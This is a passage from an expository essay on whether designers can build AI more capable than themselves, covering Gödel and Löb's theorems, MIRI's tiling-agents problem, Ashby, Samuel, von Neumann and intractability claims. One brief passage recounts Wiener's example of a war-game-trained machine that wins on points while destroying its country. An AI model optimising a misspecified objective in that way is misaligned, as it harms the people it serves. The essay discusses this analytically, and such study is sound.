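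The designer's advantage also comes rather easily. The program P only runs the successor and copies out its answers, and the designer then adds the observation that all those answers are correct. Suppose a mathematician could certify a theorem-proving program as completely reliable. On Alexander's measure the mathematician would outrank the program, even if the program had found every interesting theorem and the mathematician had only waited for the results. Most people would say the program was the better mathematician. Similarly, having Deep Blue's code didn't make its programmers better than it at chess.

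The theorem implies that if a successor is at least as intelligent as its designer on Alexander's measure, the designer either doesn't know the successor's code or doesn't know that it is truthful. It does not rule out a superior machine whose designer lacks one of these pieces of knowledge. Benacerraf's three assumptions had already led to a similar conclusion, since someone who reads the program of a machine that matches them in mathematics cannot prove both that it can do arithmetic and that it proves only what they could.

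Alexander's argument requires the designer to know that the successor is truthful. A designer who suspects, but can't prove, that a certain program stands for a very large ordinal can give the successor that claim as an axiom. If the claim is true, the successor may be truthful and more intelligent than its designer, even though the designer has read every line of its code.

Alexander gives a more systematic example in an earlier paper, *A machine that knows its own code*. He reports that there are families of truthful machines that all know each other's exact codes, but each knows the truthfulness only of the machines ranked below it. A lower machine therefore knows a higher machine's code without knowing that the higher machine is truthful.

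Engineers who train neural networks are even further from total endorsement. They can print out all of a network's parameters, but they have no proof that every statement it produces is true, and they usually know that some are false.

Alexander considers the objection that a successor can keep learning after its designer has finished building it. He answers that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, so somebody could pass them all on to the designer before comparing the two. The theorem then still holds, but only because the designer has been given everything the successor has found out. The designer would also have to know that the successor had drawn no false conclusions from those observations. In practice, a successor might be more capable because it can read more than its designer ever could.

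Alexander also allows an exception for designers who work together. If two machines each wrote half of a successor's code and kept it secret from the other, neither would know the whole program, so the successor could be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, under which no line of organisms can continue forever without sexual reproduction. A designer can also be ignorant without such secrecy, since it may know the whole program but not know that its product is truthful.

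Alexander says Gödel anticipated his argument by remarking that a creator knows all the properties of its creatures because it gave them those properties. Koellner quotes the remark in context, where Gödel was discussing whether mathematics is a human invention. The remark would support Alexander's view that designers know what they have made if it were true of machines, but it is false of most programs, for the reason Turing gave in his answer to Lovelace.

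### Writing down a stronger system

A formal system can specify a system stronger than itself. Let Con(PA) be the arithmetical statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it can't prove Con(PA), but it is routine to write the statement down and add it to PA as an axiom. The result, PA + Con(PA), proves everything PA proves and at least one truth that PA can't. A machine that could prove only the theorems of PA could print the axioms of this stronger system, but it couldn't prove the system consistent, because that would mean proving PA consistent as well.

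The new system can't prove its own consistency either, but somebody can add that statement too, and so on. Gödel noted that richer kinds of mathematics have the same effect. As Koellner explains, a system that also deals with sets of numbers proves the consistency of PA, one that deals with sets of those sets proves the consistency of that system, and so on.

Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He added a consistency statement for each finite stage, pooled all the axioms at stage ω, and continued from there. He proved that if all numbers pass some test a computer can carry out, that fact becomes provable by stage ω + 1. In *Transfinite Recursive Progressions of Axiomatic Theories* (1962), Solomon Feferman added stronger statements, that whatever the previous system proves is true. He showed that a sequence of this kind can reach every truth of arithmetic.

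This apparent recipe for unlimited intelligence depends on choosing the right programs. Many different programs stand for the same ordinal, and what a system proves at stage ω + 1 depends on which one the builder uses. In his proof, Turing hides the statement in question inside the program, so only someone who already knew that the statement was true could tell that the program stood for an ordinal. There is no mechanical way to pick out the programs that stand for ordinals, as Alexander also notes, so a machine that followed the recipe would sooner or later have to guess or stop.

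A system can therefore easily specify a successor with stronger axioms, but it is hard to keep specifying stronger ones while remaining sure that they are sound. Stronger axioms also need not bring greater ability. PA + Con(PA) is no faster than PA at ordinary arithmetic, and a mathematician who adopted it would find few everyday problems easier. The example shows that a system can specify one that exceeds it, though only slightly in this case.

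### Trusting a successor

A designer may be able to specify a more capable successor and still have no good reason to switch it on. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, have worked on this problem.

In MIRI's technical research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein explain that a designer cannot work out everything a smarter successor will do, just as Deep Blue's engineers could not foresee its moves. Existing methods might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an AI general in charge of a whole war would be harder, because its value would lie in strategies that nobody had foreseen. The designer therefore has to reason about such a system in general terms. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) study designers that do this by formal proof and face an obstacle from a theorem that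 Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Consider a statement A and a formal system F. It seems harmless for F to include the principle "if F proves A, then A is true", since anyone who trusts F already accepts it. Löb's theorem is that F can prove this principle only if it can already prove A. The proof is short:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A".
2. Make a new system by adding "A is false" to F. The new system then proves that F doesn't prove A.
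3. If F doesn't prove A, then adding "A is false" to F causes no contradiction. So the new system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the new system is inconsistent.
5. F together with "A is false" leads to a contradiction, so F proves A.

A consistent system therefore can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. It can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway.

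Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe, including actions the first machine hasn't considered. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of proof if the successor uses the same axioms. The problem is worse if the successor uses stronger axioms.

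The machine can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. For example, a designer that reasons about sets of sets of numbers can prove that a system for sets of numbers proves only true statements about arithmetic. A successor using that weaker system could then approve one that used PA, and so on. As in Alexander's chains of endorsement, each generation can vouch only for one with weaker axioms, though that successor could still be much faster and better at finding proofs. But this is a poor way for a machine to keep improving itself over thousands of generations, because it would give up part of its mathematics each time.

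Researchers have found partial ways round the obstacle. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an online post, describes one called Marcello's Waterfall, which lets an agent trust its future self. But an agent that is sure its future self will achieve the goal has no reason to work on it today, and because its future self reasons the same way, the agent puts the job off for ever. According to the post, a modified waterfall and a method called parametric polymorphism both avoid this. Another post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, explains that a solution has to strike a balance, because strong forms of trust lead to contradictions and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

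The theorems assume unlimited time and memory, which real machines don't have. That objection works against Alexander's measure of intelligence, but it is weaker here because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed.

A better reply is that designers seldom demand proof. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and they use proofs because they know of no better formal model for reasoning about a smarter agent. People trust colleagues, students and calculators because of their record, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a designer from trusting a successor for the same reason. But a good record can end, and a designer who relies on one may discover that its trust was mistaken only after it has built a successor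 smarter than itself.

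## The view that selection and learning can surpass the designer

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in 1952 that designers can make machines more capable than themselves without first understanding how those machines will do their work. He was speaking at one of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed feedback and information. His example was a mediocre chess player who builds a chess machine.

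### A mediocre player's machine

Ashby set aside machines that win by searching further ahead than people can, as Deep Blue later did. If the designer can look only three moves ahead, the machine is limited to three as well, so it can outplay the designer only by evaluating positions better.

If a mediocre chess player programs a machine with their own rules of judgement, those rules will exclude some of the best moves. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to give up a queen for a pawn will write a rule against it, and the machine will never make that move, even when it forces checkmate. The missing moves have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the designer's opinions, and Ashby proposed a random one. The machine plays games with randomly varied strategies and keeps the ones that win.

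Julian Bigelow, an engineer at the conference, objected that noise adds no information. He was right that coin tosses are no guide to good chess, but the information comes from the results of the games. Suppose a machine has 1,024 strategies to choose from and one is the best. Picking it out takes ten bits of information, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. A long enough record of wins and losses supplies all ten bits, without any from the random source. In the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's reprinted papers, the editor concludes that the machine's true designer is its explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information. Descartes's principle allows for this answer because it concerned the total cause of a thing.

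Bigelow's objection suggests that randomness is unnecessary, because a machine could also try the strategies in a fixed order. Turing had compared the two methods in 1950, using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or try numbers at random until 81 turns up. The first method never tries a number twice, but it may have to search a huge stretch that contains no solutions. Turing thought random search would be better for a learning machine, because there would usually be many satisfactory solutions to find.

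### Selection in two stages

Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He claimed that solving a problem always means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and that producing possible answers is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, for example, can be written in 73 binary digits. Air molecules turn left or right as they collide, and Ashby calculated that if these turns are read as binary digits, the equation appears in every cubic centimetre of air more than a hundred thousand times a second. False equations appear just as often. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and so becomes less productive and more selective.

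Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. Medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a worker's strength, because no machine gives out more work than someone puts in. But a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because the coal releases much more energy than the stoker spends moving it. Ashby thought a designer could likewise make a small selection that sets off a larger one.

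He illustrated this with a telephone call. Someone who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit because there are two options. This leads to a selection of 15.6 bits when a secretary finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 (2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000).

The example is weaker than it looks because nobody in it discovers anything. The caller already knew Green's name, which is enough to pick out one entry from the 50,000, and somebody had already compiled the directory. In Ashby's other example, which is better, people want a form of economic organisation that keeps unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year. They can state these conditions, and check whether a society meets them, without knowing which organisation would achieve them. A machine that found one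 would have made a selection that its designers couldn't make.

Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, called the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that stayed in the middle only when the connections had suitable settings. Bystanders could change the connections, and when the needles drifted off, the machine tried one new setting after another until they came back. Ashby had given it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out which would be needed when. The Homeostat found settings that he hadn't foreseen, although keeping four needles in the middle takes little intelligence.

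The 1956 paper also contains a theorem that if such a machine ever settles down, the state it settles in passes the test. This is true almost by definition, since the machine keeps changing until it passes. The theorem does not show whether the machine will settle within a human lifetime.

### How long the search takes

Ashby thought this was the most important objection to his method. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts, with 100 options for each. If the machine can test only complete solutions, it has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to try. At one a second, that would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. Faster hardware would hardly help, because a machine that tried a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years.

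If the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials. At one trial a second, it would finish in little more than a day. Similarly, a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most forty trials.

Few real problems come apart so neatly. The best level of wages depends on how much people invest, so nobody can settle the two questions independently. Ashby hoped that economies would split into parts that are independent for some of the time, though he admitted that nobody had properly studied this. He also described other ways to shorten a search:

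- **Models.** The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams searched for Neptune with pencil and paper, and found it in a few months. Searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.
- **Continuity.** If small changes have small effects, a few samples indicate where to look next. Aircraft designers can often move straight towards the best shape for this reason.
- **Earlier results.** Someone who has solved similar problems knows which regions probably contain no solution.

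Continuity has turned out to be especially useful because gradient descent depends on it. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error to change every parameter at once, so a network with billions of parameters can improve without anyone trying the possible combinations of values. Ashby thought chess was a misleading test of machine intelligence because it lacks continuity, as moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a lost one.

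Ashby also worked out the shortest time a search could take. In the best case, each trial rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The problem with 1,000 parts would then take about 6,644 yes-or-no answers, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write the solution down. The gap between 6,644 and 100 to the power 1,000 is so large that the length of a search depends almost entirely on the structure of the particular problem. He concluded only that his method might work.

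### Machines that learn

Turing also proposed dividing the work into two stages, first writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would write the mechanism, and education would fill the sheets. He didn't expect anyone to write a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another.

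Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. He also expected the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program in the 1950s that learned to play checkers. It scored a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied a list of features he thought might matter, but the program had to learn the right weights. It compared its score for the current position with a score obtained by looking a few moves ahead, and adjusted the weights if the two differed. One copy of the program learned this way while playing against a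 copy with fixed weights. When the learner won, its opponent received its weights. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener used these programs as evidence against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did. But machines work so much faster than people that we may understand a decision only when it is too late to stop it.

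Samuel published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He objected mainly to Wiener's alarm, and did not deny that his program could beat him. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments from around 1981 on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he was still complaining of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

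The two men meant different things by what a designer "puts in" to a machine. Samuel had put in every instruction, including those for changing the weights, but he hadn't put in the final weights and didn't know what they should be. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions, then Samuel was right, but his principle doesn't rule out a machine that plays better than its programmer.

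The list of features limited the program, however. If Samuel had overlooked something important about checkers, the program could not have learned to give it a weight. Wiener noted that the programs could consider only the factors people had given them, and that they were clumsy at finishing off a won game because they judged positions the same way throughout. AlphaZero later learned chess without such a list, from little more than the rules.

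### Making something more complex than oneself

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things can have more complex descendants. He conjectured that there is a complexity threshold. In his description, quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), "complication is degenerative" below some minimum number of parts, so any machine that makes another makes a simpler one. Above that number, machines can make others at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become explosive.

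To support the idea, he designed a machine that could reproduce. It has a builder, which assembles whatever machine a tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates the tape. If the tape describes the builder and the copier, the machine assembles a second one like itself and gives it a copy of the tape. If the tape also describes another device, the offspring will have that device too. The builder doesn't need to understand what it builds, and a larger machine only takes it longer to build.

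This is a more definite form of Kelly's suspicion that only minds above a certain level can make greater ones. But von Neumann didn't prove that his threshold exists for minds or calculate where it lies. He also had no exact definition of complication. He called it "the potentiality to do things" and said he meant how involved an object's operations are, rather than how involved the object itself is.

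Zhang and colleagues suggest using Kolmogorov complexity to define the threshold precisely as the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself. But Kolmogorov complexity measures how complicated an object is, which von Neumann wanted to distinguish from what the object can do. The choice of measure matters because Kolmogorov complexity obeys a rule that closely resembles the claim that a maker cannot surpass itself.

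Suppose a program takes no input, prints a text x and stops. The program is a description of x, so K(x) can't be greater than the program's length. This also holds for the shortest program that does the same job, so in general a program's output can't be much more complex than the program.

Printing many texts doesn't avoid the rule. A very short program can print every possible text in order of length, and will eventually print the code of a superintelligence, if such a code exists. But to find that code, you have to know its position in the list, and that position number is about as long as the code itself.

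If a computer program designs a successor without any input, the successor's code can't have a much higher Kolmogorov complexity than the designer's. This doesn't cap the successor's capability, because Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to ability. A bad chess program full of special rules may be more complex in this sense than a program that never loses.

For example, suppose a program learns checkers only by playing against itself and uses no random numbers. Its starting code and the number of games it has played determine its final weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is at most slightly higher than the code's. The program still becomes a better player through the computation it has done, which K(x) does not measure.

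The rule is also looser for a program that takes input, because its output can be as complex as the program and the input together. Random numbers and the results of experiments both count as input. The programmers who train a language model write little code compared with the amount of text they feed into it.

### Evolution as an existence proof

In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory of natural selection put absolute ignorance in the place of a maker. Its basic principle, he wrote, was that to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He thought this was plainly absurd, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett has often quoted the passage as an excellent summary of what Darwin discovered. Dennett calls the result "competence without comprehension", and he credits Turing with a similar discovery, that a machine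 can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. Engineers have made their recent progress in AI with gradient descent, which doesn't require them to understand intelligence either.

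Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, which refutes the premise that only a designer who understands a mind can make one. Its success is much weaker evidence that engineers can do the same. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, which no laboratory can replicate. That success may also have been a rare accident. People would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet even if it almost always failed elsewhere, because planets where it failed have nobody to notice. Evolution also has not produced anything more intelligent than humans, but that hardly shows that human intelligence is the maximum, since human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food people could find.

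Engineers also have advantages over evolution. They can fix faults deliberately, as Turing expected, and they can use gradient descent, copy a good design immediately, and train a machine on what people have already written. But they have to supply a test of which designs to keep, whereas evolution needs none because organisms that can't survive die. If the test rewards the wrong thing, selection will very efficiently produce machines that do the wrong thing. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to run a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that destroys the country.

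### A claimed proof that learning would take too long

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues revived the search-time objection in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The time needed to solve an intractable problem grows so fast with its size that even fairly small cases are out of reach, as with Ashby's combinations. They conclude that any AI system people make in the near future will be at best a decoy.

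Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for machine learning. She can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to use these to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only has to do better than random guessing by a margin that isn't vanishingly small. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

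The proof compares it with a problem that mathematicians already have reason to think intractable. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives a stream of examples, each of which pairs a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The argument then goes like this:

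1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem in place of examples of human behaviour.
3. If a perfect program exists, her method will find a program that beats chance. If none exists, whatever her method finds will do no better than a coin toss.
4. Testing the program on new examples shows which case holds, so her method solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
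5. Nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it would work equally well on any examples that a computer can generate quickly, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can generate quickly, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Some of these patterns, such as the output of a good encryption program, are designed to be hard to learn.

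Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would rule out things people have already done. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so one could apply the proof to the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection researchers use to test image recognition. It would then show that no machine can learn to classify them, yet machines learned to do so years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is a trivial task.

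Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a class that contains intractable puzzles. Ashby similarly said that the number of possible combinations gives only the longest time a search could take. Photographs are highly structured, and the first networks to classify them well had a layout suited to that structure. Human behaviour is structured too. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

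One way to repair the proof would be to find intractable problems within human behaviour. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as encryption, with pen and paper, and nobody could learn to predict the results from examples alone. But Guerzhoy says learning may be much easier if the examples include the working as well as the answers. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the failure has little to do with intelligence, because people couldn't predict the answers from such examples either. A machine could therefore fail at this and still be more capable than people.

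Van Rooij and Olivia Guest, one of her co-authors, restate the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without addressing this objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. Even a sound proof of intractability wouldn't support that prediction by itself, because it would only show how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, which doesn't determine how long a problem of any particular size will take. The theorem also concerns imitation of human behaviour, and a machine doesn't have to behave as people do to exceed them. Deep Blue, for example, didn't beat Kasparov by choosing the moves a person would have chosen.

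Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers what evolution implies for proofs of intractability. These proofs usually assume that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. Most experts believe this, but it remains unproved. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable, yet evolution, a physical process, produced them on Earth, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such a coincidence.

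This argument works well against the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level intelligence. It is weaker against van Rooij's theorem, which concerns learning from examples of human behaviour. Evolution didn't rely on such examples, since there were no humans to imitate. Children do learn from them, but they start with brains that evolution has already shaped for the task. Engineers would need to find a comparable starting point for a machine. Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one, and claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned.

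## The view that human cognition must be understood first

If engineers need a starting point as good as a child's, the human brain is the obvious place to look. Some writers go further and say that nobody will build a machine as intelligent as a person, let alone more intelligent, until people understand how their own minds work.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later set up an institute for brain research, made this case with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article of October 2011 in MIT Technology Review. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind by 2045, an event he called the Singularity. Kurzweil relied on exponential trends in computing, such as the rising speed of chips. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the reply into steps,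 which come to this:

1. A machine with human-level intelligence needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science has only scratched the surface of cognition, and it advances irregularly, not exponentially.
4. Duplicating a brain takes more than a good scan, because one also has to know how the parts behave.
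5. AI research is a long way from creating a mind from scratch and isn't speeding up enough to do it in time.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow both brain science and AI. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say the brain is an extreme case because "every structure has been precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution". A computer chip, by contrast, repeats the same transistor billions of times. If each discovery adds to the list of things to explain, even rapidly growing effort may bring only slow progress.

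Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. His main argument against the complexity brake was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concerns the brain, and pointed out that many existing programs are bigger.

Kurzweil was probably right that the genome's instructions for growing a brain are fairly short. But a biologist who has read all of them still can't say how the grown brain remembers a face. The complexity brake concerns how hard the grown brain is to understand, and a system with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning one that a short program can generate, can still be hard to understand.

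AI Impacts identifies a different weakness in the brake argument. Allen and Greaves say that progress is slow and the distance great, but they measure neither, so their argument doesn't support a conclusion about any particular date. It is also unclear whether an individual must understand the brain or whether a research community's collective knowledge would be enough. Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, expects neuroscientists to learn vastly more collectively, but doubts that any one of them will understand the brain much better than neuroscientists do today. That is a more practical worry than Hayek's claim that no brain can fully explain a brain, and it need not stop a research community from using the knowledge.

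The question then depends on the third route, building a mind from scratch. Allen and Greaves nearly rule this out by definition. In an extract included in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". They don't consider that training might create the software instead.

### Deutsch's missing theory

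David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks progress in AI depends on a breakthrough in philosophy, not in neuroscience. He is certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is possible. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object, including the brain. But he also wrote that the field had made no progress at all in six decades.

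Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation and then criticising the guess, rather than by extracting theories from observations. Nobody knows how to write a program that creates explanations this way, and Deutsch thinks that anyone who treats a mind as a device for turning experiences and rewards into ideas is working on the wrong problem. He expects the answer to be short, perhaps a single missing idea, because humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the secret must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Like Kurzweil's argument from the genome, this gives a reason to think that a compact answer exists, but not that it will be easy to find.

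Large language models did not change David Deutsch's mind. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he said they had roughly doubled his writing speed and were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of AGI. Asked what would count as a sign of progress, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine.

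Yet Deutsch has also accepted a test of the machine itself. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. If training produced such a model before anyone had published a theory of creativity, it would refute his claim that the theory has to come first.

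Progress in AI hasn't refuted Deutsch yet. AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures don't pass this test, because people chose the conjectures and a proof has a clear standard of success. Deutsch compares tasks with a fixed objective to mental arithmetic, which he calls mindless. He contrasts them with gardening, in which people work out what the garden should be as they go.

Deutsch's own account of human origins is a harder objection for him to answer. In the same interview, he suggests that creativity evolved because it helped early humans learn customs and skills from one another, and that for hundreds of thousands of years they rarely used it for anything else. If so, evolution produced creatures capable of science without having a theory of creativity or selecting for scientific ability. Popper's method of trial and the elimination of error is also a kind of selection, much like Ashby's.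 Deutsch could reply that engineers won't repeat evolution's success by accident, but that is a guess about the difficulty and doesn't show that they need a theory.

### What AI has borrowed from brains

A more modest version of the view holds that brain science is the best guide available, though not a strict requirement. Demis Hassabis, who studied the brain's memory systems before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defended it with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). They argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs are intelligent. The human brain is the only intelligent design known to work, so it makes sense to search near it. Brain science can suggest new methods, and it can also encourage engineers to persist with a method that isn't yet performing well, if the brain turns out to use it. Hassabis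 and his colleagues want to know what the brain computes and by what procedure, and care much less about how its cells carry the procedure out.

The idea for artificial neural networks came from the brain, and so did their most successful design for recognising images. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found what they called simple cells, which responded to an edge at one angle in one spot, and complex cells, which responded to the edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a layered artificial network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation.

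A modern convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across a picture and computes a score at each position, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a whisker looks like in each corner. It then keeps the highest score in each neighbourhood and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The brain clearly influenced this design, but the engineers borrowed only a layout. Hubel and Wiesel had explained the early stages of sight but not how a cat recognises a mouse, and the network's weights came from training.

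Temporal-difference learning, a method by which programs learn to predict rewards, came from the study of animal behaviour. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell will also come to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if food has never followed the light. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted a rule that would explain this. Let V(s) be the reward that the learner expects from situation s. When s leads to a new situation s′ with an immediate reward r, the learner changes V(s) by a fraction of

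r + V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the bell has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and the fraction is one half. When the light comes on and the bell follows, the difference is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises to 0.5 without any food. A program can therefore learn from each change in its predictions instead of waiting for the end of the game. Programs using this method later played backgammon at expert level.

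Samuel's checkers program had done something similar in the 1950s, when it compared its score for one position with its score a few moves later, so engineers had partly found the idea without studying animals. Later, the theory from AI also helped scientists understand the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain brain cells in monkeys that release the chemical dopamine behave as if they signal this same difference. The cells fire at an unexpected reward, but once the animal has learned to predict the reward, they fire at the cue that predicts it. If the reward then fails to arrive, their activity drops.

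The case for some other borrowings from brain science is weaker. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games stored its past experiences and learned from them again later. Hassabis and colleagues say this "experience replay" came directly from theories of how the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays events during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in 1992 to make learning programs more efficient, three years before the main paper they cite for the brain theory. Hassabis and colleagues also connect brain research with attention, the mechanism today's language models depend on to concentrate on the most relevant parts of their input. Zador, Escola and colleagues very much want brain science to matter, but they call that inspiration loose in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023).

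They also concede that the brain findings AI uses are often decades old. They propose more research on what they call NeuroAI, with a new goal, the embodied Turing test. An artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from a real beaver's, including how it builds a dam. They argue that movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought in very little time, so once engineers can match a mouse's intelligence, the remaining step to human intelligence should be fairly small.

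Language models have since taken the steps in the opposite order, with great success at abstract work and much less at the skills a mouse has. That counts against the roadmap, but not against the claim that the animal skills are hard. In October, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 476* on a test of what people can infer from a picture or video, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 per cent, and the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. Clark was more impressed by how much general-purpose language models could do of a task that many had expected to need a different kind of system.

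The programme still has influential supporters. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, a paper from June 2025, describes a workshop where the neuroscientists Andreas Tolias and Doris Tsao, two of Zador's co-authors, spoke on "A Less Artificial Intelligence" and on fulfilling NeuroAI's potential. Evelina Fedorenko presented language models there as models of how the human brain processes language, another case of AI influencing brain science. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in June that Hassabis doubts that models which improve themselves through text and code alone will reach AGI. He thinks they must also understand the physical world, and links this to his 2007 research on the hippocampus, which led him to see human imagination as a kind of physics simulator.

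### The bitter lesson

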